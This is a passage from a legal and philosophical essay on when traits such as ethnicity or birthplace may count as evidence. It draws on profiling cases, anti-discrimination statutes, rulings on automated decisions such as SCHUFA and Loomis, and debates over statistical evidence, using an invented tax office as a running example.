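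Under the new order, agents must consider all the circumstances and may not rely solely on the fact that someone looks Latino and seems to be poor or working class. According to *Federal Judge Grants Injunction Against DHS from Conducting Stops without Suspicion* (2026), this applies even when they are looking for a particular person who fits that description. So agents with a warrant for one Latino labourer may not stop every Latino labourer in the neighbourhood. Unlike the 2025 order, the prohibition does not mention language or location, but agents still need reasonable suspicion about the individual. The judge said the stops had lacked an "individualized, particularized assessment", as quoted by Pinder (2026) in *Calif. judge cites 'mountain of evidence' ICE racially profiled Latinos*.

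The order covers Los Angeles and six neighbouring counties, with exceptions for ports of entry and checkpoints. Matthews (2026) reports in *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* that the government has appealed. As of early December 2026, no higher court appears to have ruled on the appeal.

The two California cases also show how hard it can be to prove a sole basis. The officers in 1973 admitted theirs. Half a century later, the plaintiffs needed body-camera footage, text messages and sworn testimony from agents, while the government answered that it trains its agents to follow the law. A tax office that uses a model is easier to check in one respect, because an auditor can change the birthplace in a file, rerun the program and see whether the result changes. But this tests whether birthplace was decisive, which is different from whether it was the sole basis.

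### Border checks in Europe

European human rights law can prohibit treating people differently because of their ethnicity even when ethnicity isn't the only reason. In 1999 police at a checkpoint in the Russian Caucasus turned back Ilyas Timishev, a Chechen lawyer, because they had orders not to let Chechens through. In *Timishev v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that no difference in treatment based "exclusively or to a decisive extent" on ethnic origin can be justified in a modern democratic society. The court didn't have to decide whether ethnicity can be a less than decisive factor, because the officers had no other reason to stop him.

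The Dutch border police, the Koninklijke Marechaussee, pulled aside a passenger called Bamenga, who was born in Congo, for an extra check. He later learned that they had suspected him of being a "Nigerian money smuggler". Courthouse News reports that the police said ethnicity could indicate smuggling or human trafficking, but that they considered it only together with other factors. Bamenga, another traveller and several organisations sued.

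According to the claimants' pleadings, published by Amnesty Netherlands (2021), the State argued that officers may use ethnicity as long as it is not "a decisive or determining element" of the selection, a test it derived from an earlier Dutch Supreme Court judgment about traffic checks. The claimants argued that any use of ethnicity was discrimination. In September 2021 the District Court in The Hague allowed the practice provided that ethnicity was not the only criterion. The police announced a month later that they would stop using ethnicity anyway, after a public outcry.

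In February 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. DutchNews.nl's *Border police ethnic profiling is discriminatory, appeal court rules* (2023) quotes the presiding judge: "This is discrimination on the basis of race". The ruling is close to an any-factor rule, but the court left an exception for very special circumstances. The State did not appeal, and the judgment became final, according to *Royal Netherlands Military Constabulary finally banned from profiling based on ethnicity* (2023) by Houthoff, the claimants' law firm.

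The tax office's figures show a weakness in the State's argument. At the 25% threshold, birthplace affects the scores but never changes who is investigated, so it is useless to the office. At 35% it becomes useful because it determines the outcome. Similarly, officers at an airport gate lose nothing by ignoring ethnicity if it never changes their decisions, and if it sometimes does, it is decisive for the passengers concerned.

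The State could reply that "decisive" means something like "dominant". In the tax office, a mismatch multiplies the odds of fraud by 20, while being born in region B instead of region A roughly doubles them. On this reading, birthplace is a minor factor even for the 264 people who would not have been investigated without it. The phrase "to a decisive extent" can mean either. But if only dominant factors count, an authority could let ethnicity settle thousands of close cases as long as each also had some stronger evidence. The decisive-factor rule would then be little better than a sole-basis rule.

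The Dutch ruling matters beyond airports. In Leiden University's *Maartje van der Woude on discrimination at border controls* (2023), van der Woude, a law professor, connects it with the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax office checked people with dual passports more thoroughly. A tax office that uses birthplace as one input among many does something similar to what the border police did, though a court would first have to decide whether birthplace amounts to race or ethnic origin.

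### "Solely" and "motivating factor" in American statutes

American anti-discrimination statutes include all three kinds of rule. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bars federally funded programmes from excluding an otherwise qualified person "solely by reason of" disability. Read literally, this allows a college to reject an applicant partly for her disability if it also has another genuine reason.

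A company that ran a retirement home dismissed a nurse, Susan Lewis, after what it described as an outburst at work. Lewis believed the real reason was a medical condition that made walking difficult, and she sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The trial judge borrowed "solely" from the Rehabilitation Act, an earlier statute, and told the jury that Lewis could win only if her disability was the sole reason for her dismissal. She lost, and on appeal she argued that it should be enough for disability to be a motivating factor.

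In *Lewis v. Humboldt Acquisition Corporation* (2012), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected both the "solely" test that the trial judge had applied and the "motivating factor" test, because neither term appears in the relevant part of the Americans with Disabilities Act. It granted Lewis a new trial under a decisive-factor rule, which required her to show that the company would not have dismissed her if she had not had a disability.

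Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, has become stricter. While debating the bill in 1964, Congress rejected an amendment that would have put "solely" before "because of". In 1991 Congress made it unlawful for race, colour, religion, sex or national origin to be "a motivating factor" in an employment decision, even when other factors also motivated the decision.

The Supreme Court applied this wording in *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003). Catharina Costa, the only woman in her job at a Las Vegas casino's warehouse, had a physical altercation with a male colleague. The casino suspended him for five days but dismissed her, citing her disciplinary record. She produced evidence that supervisors had treated her more harshly than the men. The judge told the jury that Costa should win if her sex was a motivating factor, even if the casino also had a lawful reason. The jury found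 for her, and the Supreme Court upheld the instruction.

But Congress limited the remedies for cases where the trait made no difference to the decision. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway has still broken the law. A court can declare the violation, order the employer to change its practice and award legal fees, but it cannot award damages or reinstate the employee. An employer whose hiring model used national origin the way the tax office uses birthplace at the 25% threshold would be in this position. This seems a sensible compromise, since it discourages employers from giving weight to the trait without compensating anyone for a loss they would have suffered anyway.

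### Decisions made solely by machine

Rules about automation raise a parallel question. They forbid decisions made without real human involvement, but it is hard to say how far a person may rely on a score before the decision is in effect automated.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores when sentencing but not to make them "determinative". A judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The trial judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the probability of reoffending. The company that makes COMPAS kept its method secret, so Loomis could not check how it had reached his scores. The trial judge had said he would have imposed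 the same sentence without them.

Loomis also objected that the program took his sex into account. The court allowed this use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates, so a program that ignored sex would be less accurate. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. The court thus limited the weight of the score but allowed a protected characteristic to be one of its inputs.

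In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice broadly interpreted the words "based solely on automated processing" in Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, a credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

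The Court of Justice disagreed. Its test was whether a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the customer could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have no duty to give one, or from the bank, which would not know how the score worked.

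Article 22 still contains the word "solely", but after SCHUFA, having a human make the final decision is not enough to take a score outside the article. This comes close to a decisive-factor rule for automated scores. The Court gave no percentage for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so a lender that follows the score in 70% of cases has little guidance.

The tax office could face the same argument. If its program lists the 264 taxpayers and inspectors open a file on every one of them, the list determines whom the office investigates, whatever the inspectors' formal powers. A court would still have to decide whether an investigation affects people as significantly as a refused loan, and a statute might authorise the procedure under one of the exceptions to Article 22. The office would have a better claim to human involvement if inspectors studied each return and dropped half of the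 cases, but birthplace would remain a factor in the scores either way.

A person can sometimes use the right to an explanation to find out that a trait was decisive. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It suggested that one way to provide this might be to explain how far different data would have led to a different result. If the tax office had to give that kind of explanation, it would have to tell an honest member of group B that it would not have investigated her if she had been born elsewhere.

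Only the air passenger judgment, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), deals thoroughly with both protected grounds and automation. An EU directive requires airlines to give passengers' booking data to national authorities, which compare it with databases and predetermined criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The directive forbids criteria based on race, ethnic origin, religion, health and several other characteristics. The Court of Justice added that neutrally worded criteria must not put people with protected characteristics at a particular disadvantage, and that the criteria must take account of evidence both for and against a passenger.

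The directive also forbids authorities to make a decision that harms a passenger solely on the basis of the automated result. A human has to review each match individually. To show why this matters, the Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, review showed at least five out of six people identified by the automated checks to be false matches. The tax office's list has a lower error rate, but more than half of the people on it (144 of 264) are still honest.

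The Court also excluded self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It reasoned that nobody may be able to tell why such a system matched a particular passenger, and then neither the reviewer nor a court can check whether the reason was lawful. This goes further than requiring a human to sign off on the result. The ruling doesn't clearly exclude a model whose weights are fixed after training, like the tax office's, but an authority using one would still need to explain its matches.

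Recent reforms focus on the human's role. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced the "no meaningful human involvement" test. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling was used to reach the decision, which resembles the question in SCHUFA. The Act still permits most solely automated decisions that do not use especially sensitive data, as long as people can learn about the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention.

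In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may take solely automated decisions. The proposal would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Data-protection authorities have tended to read "necessary" more strictly.

California's privacy agency finalised rules for businesses in September 2025 that define human involvement more concretely than the European texts do. The person must know how to interpret the program's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An inspector could meet all three conditions while working through the tax office's list, on which every name comes from group B. Experiments can measure how often reviewers who meet such conditions correct a program.

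## What makes a fact evidence about this act rather than about people of a certain kind?

Rules that limit the use of traits often rest on the assumption that a trait is worse evidence than a fact about what someone did. In the invented tax office the trait is weaker evidence, since birth in region B has a likelihood ratio of only 1.35 and a mismatch between declared and reported income has one of 20. But weakness can't be the only objection, because people also resist some statistical evidence that is very strong. Philosophers and legal scholars look for what else might be wrong with such evidence by comparing cases in which the probability of guilt is the same and only the kind of evidence differs.

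### The gatecrashers

A thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten bought tickets. All we know about John is that he was in the crowd, so the probability that he got in without paying is 99%. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) observes that it seems wrong to convict him on this basis, but fine to convict him on a video recording that made his guilt equally probable.

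In an older version by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 499 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid. A civil court usually requires a probability just above 50%, and the probability that any given spectator did not pay is 50.1%. Kotsoglou (2022) points out in *The Specific Evidence Rule* that the same reasoning works against every spectator. The organisers could therefore win 1,000 lawsuits, including 499 against people who had paid.

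Real courts have refused such claims. In 1941 a bus in Massachusetts forced a driver to swerve into a parked car. She could not identify the bus, but only one company ran a line on that street. The state's highest court ruled that "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her claim, but that this was not enough (Smith 2018, *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*).

Courts are not consistent about this. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) describes how they base liability on statistics in lawsuits over harmful substances. Krauss (2022) argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that statistics can be enough even for a criminal conviction.

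John's presence in the stadium is something he did, not a trait. Anyone can check it, and it is closely tied to the suspected offence, but it doesn't indicate whether he paid. The only evidence of that is the ticket sales, which describe the crowd as a whole. So even when a fact is very close to the act, the case against someone may depend almost entirely on figures about other people.

### Causes

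Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a driver who swerves at night to avoid a cab. The driver could not see its colour, but a company called Red Cab operated six out of ten cabs in town that night. If a witness said the cab looked red, most people would be much more willing to hold Red Cab liable. Thomson suspects this is because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red. The company's share of the town's cabs has no such connection with the accident.

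Thomson's causal connection can run in several directions. The act may cause the evidence, as when a red cab causes someone to see the color red. The evidence may point to a cause of the act, such as a drunken party that Red Cab gave for its drivers that evening. Or the act and the evidence may have the same cause. If a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on and its driver seemed drunk, the drunkenness would explain both crashes.

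Statistics can pass this test too. Suppose someone claims that an employer rejected him because of his race, and the employer's workforce differs widely in racial composition from the local population. A policy of discrimination would explain both the figures and the rejection.

According to Thomson, the causal connection matters because it supplies a kind of guarantee that a high probability does not. If Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, Alfred can be 95% sure that Bert will lose, but he should not tell Bert "I know you will lose" and encourage him to throw the tickets away. Alfred could say this if he had inside information that someone had rigged the draw. Like Alfred's statement, a jury's verdict invites other people to rely on it, so it should not be true only by luck.

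The income mismatch fits this account well. If a taxpayer left €15,000 out of a return, the omission caused the mismatch, whereas fraud cannot cause a person's birthplace. But a birthplace might help to cause fraud. If people in region B grow up among relatives who never declare cash wages, being raised there could lead someone to commit fraud, much as the party could lead a driver to crash. Thomson explains an "appropriate" causal connection mainly by examples, and they do not obviously exclude this one.

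Smith objects that a court with no reason to doubt a witness is entitled to rely on his testimony, even if he lied or hallucinated and the accident therefore did not cause the testimony in the right way. Enoch and colleagues object that Thomson's argument depends on a causal theory of knowledge that almost all philosophers have abandoned.

### Sensitivity to the truth

Enoch and colleagues propose a test that does not mention causes. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. For example, someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket may be almost certain that it lost, but would be equally certain if it had won. If they had read the winning numbers in the newspaper, their belief would be sensitive, because the newspaper would most probably have printed the ticket's numbers if it had won.

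If John had bought a ticket, the organisers would have had the same statistics against him, so a conviction based on them is not sensitive. A video recording would most probably have shown something different. The tax office's two facts differ in the same way. If a taxpayer who committed fraud had instead declared everything, there would most probably have been no mismatch, since 97% of honest taxpayers don't have one, but the taxpayer's birthplace would have been the same.

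Smith gives counterexamples in both directions. During a riot, a hundred people carry televisions out of a shop, and only one of them has paid. The police catch Joe with one of the televisions. Suppose he stole it, and had no plan to get a television until he saw the looting. If he hadn't stolen it, he would have left with nothing and the evidence against him would not exist, so the evidence is sensitive. It still seems wrong to convict him on it. In the second example, a witness correctly reports that a bus belonged to a certain company, but she has a secret grudge and would have blamed that company even if the bus had belonged to another. Her testimony is not sensitive, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge can properly accept it.

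A court can't tell whether the evidence against Joe is sensitive without first deciding whether he is guilty. Smith concludes that sensitivity could not serve as a standard of proof, because a court has to reach its verdict from the evidence in front of it. Enoch and Spectre continued to defend sensitivity in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019) against a rival proposal, which requires that a verdict could not easily have been wrong.

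Enoch and colleagues don't think the law should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their own children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and another that convicts fewer innocent people. They consider preferring the first, less accurate system a kind of fetishism.

They distrust statistics in court because of the incentives that convicting on statistics would create. John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If courts convict on attendance figures and 98% of the crowd have not paid, they will convict him whether or not he pays, so the penalty gives him no reason to pay. A legal penalty deters people only if breaking the law makes punishment more likely. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* repeats that this argument, not the one about knowledge, supports conclusions about the law of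 evidence.

### What calls for an explanation

Smith's own answer starts from whether misleading evidence needs an explanation. If a witness swears that she saw Joe steal a television and he did not, there must be some explanation, perhaps that she lied or that someone else looked like him. But if the only evidence is that Joe has one of 100 televisions, 99 of which were stolen, he may simply be the person who paid, and there is nothing more to explain.

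Smith says that evidence "normically supports" a claim if the evidence being true and the claim false would require more explanation than both being true. He suggests that courts should require normic support in addition to a high probability. Unlike sensitivity, normic support does not depend on facts that the court can't know.

If an honest taxpayer has a mismatch, something must have gone wrong, such as a typing error in the employer's payroll department. An honest person's birth in region B needs no such explanation. But an event that needs an explanation can still be common. Of the 471 taxpayers with a mismatch, 291 are honest, so the tax office would still have to meet Smith's other requirement, a high enough probability, before it penalised anyone.

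DNA evidence is a problem for this account, as Smith acknowledges. Police sometimes run DNA from a crime scene through a database and match it to someone they had no other reason to suspect. A coincidental match would be extremely unlikely, but it would need no special explanation. Smith's standard would therefore rule out a conviction based on the match alone, though courts have upheld such convictions. In one Tennessee case, the probability that a random person would match was between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 185 billion.

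In *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, Di Bello argues that the difficulty applies to almost every other kind of evidence. Two people might have indistinguishable fingerprints, and an innocent defendant might look like the culprit. If the mere possibility of a coincidence disqualifies DNA, it also disqualifies fingerprints and eyewitness identification. A standard meant to explain how courts treat evidence would then reject much of the evidence they accept.

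### Ruling out alternatives

On another view, proof depends on which ways the claim could be false the evidence rules out. In *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, Gardiner (2019) gives the example of a woman who claims that a man agreed to a contract with her. She may have misunderstood him, so she produces a document with his signature. She may have forged the signature, so a notary confirms recording the signing. The woman and the notary might be conspiring, but a court can normally ignore that remote possibility. A higher standard of proof requires the evidence to rule out more remote possibilities.

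In Gardiner's version of the gatecrasher case, 100 people attend a rodeo but only 40 paid. The organisers sue people chosen arbitrarily from the crowd. It is an ordinary possibility that any given person sued had paid, and the attendance figures don't rule it out.

The philosopher Sarah Moss applies a similar idea to profiling, arguing that people have a moral duty to keep in mind that an individual may be an exception to a statistical generalisation. Gardiner replies that this could reward thoughtlessness. If a possibility becomes relevant only when someone considers it, a prejudiced juror who never imagines that the defendant is an exception doesn't have to rule that out. Gardiner therefore makes relevance depend largely on what society is like. If police officers often plant drugs, for instance, the possibility that they did so is relevant even if it never occurs to the jurors.

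This account's weakness is that Gardiner leaves open what exactly makes a possibility remote. Only 1% of the stadium crowd had paid, so a defender of the account has to explain why the possibility that John was among them is not remote. Without an independent test of remoteness, the account comes close to restating the intuition it was supposed to explain.

It does, however, point to a practical advantage of the mismatch. An inspector who sees two different income figures can ask for payslips to find out whether the employer made a mistake, but a birthplace gives the inspector no particular document to ask for.

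Gardiner also distinguishes the standard for a verdict from the standard for suspicion. Police may detain several people for a crime that only one person can have committed, so the standard for suspicion cannot require them to rule out innocence in each case. The tax office is at the suspicion stage. When it uses both facts, it opens 264 files, 144 of them on honest taxpayers, and this isn't necessarily improper. An official could accept that statistics alone never prove guilt and still use birthplace to decide whom to investigate.

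### All evidence rests on generalisations

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer is more sceptical, as Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) report in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*. He argues that all evidence relies on generalisations, so none of it is about one individual alone. A court believes an eyewitness because people who see something in good light are usually right about it. If a witness is 70% reliable at recognising a company's buses, as in an example by Enoch and colleagues, about 30 of every 100 buses she attributes to the company will belong to someone else. The tax office's mismatch also depends on a generalisation, because nobody could say that its likelihood ratio is 20 without records of other taxpayers.

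Di Bello and colleagues accept all this but still see a difference. Suppose a witness saw a young man running from a burglary, and the defendant is a young man. Then suppose there was no witness, but statistics show that young men commit more burglaries than older men. Both arguments rely on the defendant being a young man, a feature he shares with millions of people. But only the witness connects a young man with a particular house at a particular time.

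They call evidence "case-specific" if it supports the claim that the defendant committed one identifiable crime on a certain date in a certain place. The evidence need not identify one person, but it must have a presumed causal connection to the crime. Drugs in a suitcase, with the suitcase owner's fingerprints on the packaging, would qualify.

A fact can be evidence about a particular act without being a result of it, so this distinction differs from the one between trace and predictive evidence. A trace, such as a fingerprint, is something the crime left behind, while predictive evidence, such as a motive, makes a crime more likely in advance. A defendant's documented quarrel with the victim is predictive, but it concerns this crime, and courts readily accept it as evidence of motive.

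### This crime or some crime

Di Bello and colleagues argue that profiles are no evidence at all that a defendant is guilty of the crime charged. They define a profile as stable characteristics, such as age, upbringing or criminal history, that are plausibly related to a type of crime. The definition is wider than "trait" because it includes a criminal record. It excludes presence in the gatecrashers' crowd, which has only an incidental connection with failing to pay.

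*United States v. Vue*, a 1994 case in which two brothers of Hmong ancestry faced drug charges in Minneapolis, illustrates the opposing view. According to law enforcement data, 95% of smuggling cases in the city involved Hmong people, who made up 6% of the population. Dividing 95% by 6% gives a likelihood ratio of about 15. Someone had also sent a package of drugs to the brothers' address. If the package alone made the probability of guilt 50%, their ancestry would seem to raise it to more than 90%.

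Di Bello and colleagues reject that last step because it confuses the generic hypothesis, that a person has committed or will commit some crime of this type, with the specific hypothesis, that the person committed the crime he is on trial for. The 95% figure comes from smuggling cases of every kind, so it may strongly support the generic hypothesis, but a trial is about the specific one.

To calculate a specific likelihood ratio, a court would need to know how common the profile is among people who commit crimes like this one and among people who did not commit this crime. For a rare crime, the second figure is roughly the profile's share of the population. The first is harder to find because crimes of the same type differ in place, time and method, and different kinds of people may commit them.

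An appendix to the paper works through an invented example in which there are four equally common kinds of burglary and people with previous convictions make up 1% of the population.

| Kind of burglary | Burglars with a record | Likelihood ratio of a record |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy area, daytime | 40% | 40 |
| Wealthy area, night | 70% | 70 |
| Low-income area, daytime | 90% | 90 |
| Low-income area, night | 95% | 95 |
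| All burglaries | 74% | 74 |

A court that used the overall figure for a daytime burglary in a wealthy area would overstate the ratio by 85%, using 74 instead of the correct 40. If the court did not know which kind of burglary it was, the correct ratio could be anywhere from 40 to 95. Di Bello and colleagues conclude that the specific ratio is then "effectively undefined".

### Is a profile really no evidence?

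That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers. If the four kinds of burglary are equally common and nothing indicates which kind this one is, the probability that the burglar has a record is the average of the four figures, or 74%. Di Bello and colleagues calculate the overall figure the same way, so a court that doesn't know the subclass ends up with the generic ratio.

They anticipate this reply and compare the case to an eyewitness identification made in light that may have been good or hopeless. They think a court should admit that it can't tell whether such testimony is evidence at all, rather than average over the possibilities. This warning is reasonable when nobody knows how often the light is bad. But their appendix states exactly how common each kind of burglary is, which is the information needed to take an average.

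Even without averaging, we know that the ratio is at least 40. The tax office's mismatch has a ratio of 20, and nobody would call it worthless. Di Bello and colleagues say at one point that the specific ratio is close to one, but no row of their table gives a ratio near one. Their example shows that a generic statistic can exaggerate the strength of a profile, but it doesn't show that the profile has no strength.

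The Vue figures lead to a similar result. Hmong ancestry would be worthless as evidence about a particular kind of smuggling only if Hmong people accounted for about 6% of those cases, the same as their share of the population. Such cases could make up at most about 5% of all smuggling in the city, since otherwise the overall Hmong share could not reach 95%. This calculation takes the police data at face value, but the data can only cover smuggling that officers detected.

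The two hypotheses are also more closely related than the argument implies, because anyone who committed this burglary is a burglar. Suppose the evidence leaves a 50% chance that a man committed this burglary, a 10% chance that he has committed or will commit only others, and a 40% chance that he is not a burglar. Proof that he is a burglar would eliminate the last possibility and raise the probability that he committed this one to 50 ÷ 60, or about 83%. This shows how such evidence could raise the probability of specific guilt, which Di Bello and colleagues say is unclear. A profile is weaker than proof, however, and might be evidence only of other burglaries.

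A profile seems to prove little partly because even a high ratio may leave guilt very improbable. For example, a town might have 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 have a record, and one of the 100,000 commits a daytime burglary in a wealthy street. By the appendix's figures, there is a 40% chance that the burglar is among the 1,000. Each of them then has, on average, a 1 in 2,500 chance of being guilty, compared with 1 in 165,000 for everyone else. Someone with a record is about 66 times as likely to be the burglar as someone without one, but is still almost certainly innocent.

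Another reason applies when a court combines a profile with other evidence. In the Vue calculation, a ratio of 15 raised the probability of guilt from 50% to more than 90%. The calculation assumes that ancestry distinguishes the guilty from the innocent as well among recipients of drug packages as it does in the whole city. But if smugglers often send drugs to Hmong addresses without the residents' knowledge, most innocent recipients will be Hmong too. If 80% of them are, the ratio falls to 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, and the probability of guilt rises only from 50% to 54%. Here the mistake is in the figure for innocent people, which Di Bello and colleagues treat as the easy part.

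Neither difficulty removes birthplace from the tax office's calculations. The office knows who filed each return and has to find out whether there was a crime, whereas police investigating a burglary know there was a crime and have to find out who did it. The office's records count frauds on these same returns, so it does not have to infer "this fraud" from "some fraud at some time". And because its mismatch figures are the same in both regions, birthplace is as strong evidence when combined with a mismatch as it is alone. If honest people in group B had more mismatches because their employers kept careless records, birthplace would make less difference.

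### Crimes that have not happened

There can be evidence about a particular future crime, even though it has left no fingerprints and has no witnesses. If someone threatens a neighbour and then buys a gun, Thomson's account would treat those facts as pointing forward to the crime. But many forecasts are not about a particular act. A judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial, for example, wants to know whether that person will commit any crime if released.

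That is a generic hypothesis, and profiles can be strong evidence for it. Di Bello and colleagues therefore expect less resistance to profiles in such decisions. They suggest that this partly explains why judges making pretrial decisions may consider a defendant's age, employment and history of drug use. They add that racial profiling is still prohibited in pretrial decisions, for ethical and legal reasons.

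Di Bello and colleagues make the same distinction outside the courts. A man who walks into a high-crime area may become more alert because of a statistical pattern. If someone then robs him and he seizes the nearest person from an ethnic group he associates with crime, he accuses that person without any evidence connecting them to the robbery. Di Bello and colleagues take no position on whether either reaction is morally right, but by their account only the accusation is a mistake about evidence.

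Di Bello and colleagues accept that a profile can be good evidence of offending in general, so the argument about specificity gives the EU ban on crime prediction little support when a forecast is that broad. Lawmakers could still object that a particular prediction is inaccurate, but they would need other grounds for banning accurate ones.

Incentives are one possible ground. Suppose every investigation by the tax office uncovers any fraud there is. If the office uses only the mismatch, everyone who commits fraud has a 60% chance of being investigated. If it adds birthplace and keeps its 35% threshold, the chance is still 60% in group B but falls to zero in group A. People in group A who learn how the office chooses cases can cheat without risk. This is a reason not to use birthplace even together with a stronger fact, a combination the EU ban allows. But the office could meet the objection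 by checking some returns from group A at random, so incentives alone would not justify a complete ban.

By the same reasoning, a criminal record is different from a birthplace. Someone who has already decided to commit a crime can change neither. But as Enoch and colleagues point out, using criminal records gives people a reason not to acquire one. Using birthplaces can't influence people in this way, because they don't choose where they are born.

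Kotsoglou argues that courts demand specific evidence because of a political value, respect for personal autonomy, and that no scientific fact about statistics requires them to. In the American *Shonubi* litigation, an appeals court insisted on "specific proof", and the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, complied but complained that the requirement had no legal basis. A legislature can supply one by statute, but it still has to decide whether judging people by accurate generalisations about their traits wrongs them.

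## Is it wrong to judge people by traits that do predict behaviour?

In the invented tax office, birth in region B does predict fraud, so an objection to using it needs a ground other than inaccuracy. Texas accepted such an objection in 2000. Monahan (2006), in *A Jurisprudence of Risk Assessment*, describes the capital murder case of Victor Saldano, in which the jury had to decide whether he would remain a threat to society if he lived. An expert witness for the state counted his Hispanic ethnicity as a sign of future dangerousness, and the jury sentenced him to death. When the case reached the US Supreme Court, Texas conceded that the use of race had seriously undermined the fairness of the process. The concession did not depend on whether the expert had the statistics right. Saldano got a new hearing and was sentenced to death again, and the legislature barred prosecutors from offering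 race or ethnicity as evidence of future crime.

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what makes such evidence unfair, and their answers support different rules.

### The case for accurate generalisations

Frederick Schauer holds that all evidence relies on generalisations, and he defends generalisations about groups as long as they are accurate. Someone who ignores an accurate generalisation makes more mistakes, and those mistakes harm other people. So a judgement can't be wrong merely because it rests on a generalisation about a group.

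The tax office can quantify those mistakes. Suppose it has enough staff for only 264 investigations. It could choose by lot from the 471 taxpayers with a mismatch, or investigate only the 264 of them who are in group B.

| | Lottery (average result) | Group B only |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds found | 101 | 120 |
| Honest people investigated in group A | 82 | 0 |
| Honest people investigated in group B | 81 | 144 |

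If the office ignores birthplace, it misses 19 more frauds and investigates 19 more honest people. Anyone who objects to using birthplace has to explain why the office should accept these extra errors.

A predictive trait can sometimes be left out with almost no loss of accuracy. The MacArthur study, a large American research project, followed psychiatric patients after they left hospital. Monahan reports that the odds of a violent act in the first several months were 85% higher for African American patients than for white patients. Yet when the researchers removed race from their models, accuracy barely changed.

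Schauer accepts that a law may forbid officials to consider race even where it is relevant, because people who are free to consider it tend to give it too much weight. This reason applies more strongly to a border guard's hunches than to a model trained on complete and accurate records, though real records are seldom complete or accurate.

### Control over the trait

One common objection is that people should be disadvantaged only for things they could have controlled. Nobody controls where they are born, so on this view it is unfair for an official to count someone's birthplace against them. In 1979, the legal scholar Barbara Underwood discussed control as a test for which predictive factors to allow.

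Monahan, who cites Underwood, sorts ten proven risk factors for violence by whether they concern what a person is, has, has done or has had done to them. He then considers which of them American courts should use when sentencing criminals and when committing people with a mental disorder to compulsory treatment.

| What the person | Risk factors | Use in sentencing? | Use in compulsory treatment? |
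|---|---|---|---|
| Is | Age, sex, personality | No | Yes |
| Is | Race or ethnicity | No | No |
| Has | Major mental disorder, personality disorder, substance abuse disorder | No | Yes |
| Has done | Earlier crime and violence | Yes | Yes |
| Has had done to them | A harmful family environment, abuse | No | Yes |

The rules for sentencing and compulsory treatment differ because a sentence expresses blame, and Monahan argues that people deserve blame only for what they have done. A young man does not deserve a longer sentence for being young. Compulsory treatment involves no blame and concerns only future behaviour, so courts may use any predictor of violence except race. The US Constitution requires an extremely close connection between a racial classification and its purpose, and the MacArthur study found a correlation of only 0.12 between race and violence.

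On this view, a person's control over a factor matters when the state assigns blame, but it is much less clear that it matters when the state is only gathering information. Police may question a man who looks like a bank robber, even though he can't control his appearance. Similarly, an honest taxpayer can't control a careless payroll department, but few people would say that the tax office must ignore the mismatch it causes. Control is also not enough to make a factor fair, since it would be wrong to investigate people because of their religion even though they can change it.

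The argument that people should not be judged by traits they did not choose supports an any-factor rule for punishment, which would bar such traits from counting at all. A commentator whom Monahan quotes objects to letting unchosen group membership determine a sentence "to any degree". Under this argument, courts could still consider past crimes, since people normally choose to commit them, but not a diagnosis or a history of abuse. The argument gives little support to any rule about whom to investigate.

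### Treating people as individuals

Judges often say that the state must treat people as individuals. If an official infers something about a woman from her ancestry, he treats her as an interchangeable member of a group, and this wrongs her even if the inference is statistically sound.

*Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (Eidelson, 2020) traces this idea through US Supreme Court decisions. When the Court struck down a rule that let only people of Hawaiian ancestry vote for certain trustees, it wrote that judging people by ancestry "demeans the dignity and worth of a person". In *Powers v. Ohio*, a prosecutor had removed Black jurors from the trial of a white man. Justice Antonin Scalia saw no insult in this, reasoning that all groups tend to have particular sympathies and hostilities. The majority answered that "race cannot be a proxy for determining juror bias or competence".

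The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raises a strong objection to this argument. If treating people as individuals means considering the available information about them, an official who ignores birthplace treats them less as individuals. A tax office that uses only the mismatch sorts taxpayers into two categories, and one that also uses birthplace sorts them into four. A defender of the argument therefore needs "treating people as individuals" to mean something other than using more detail about them.

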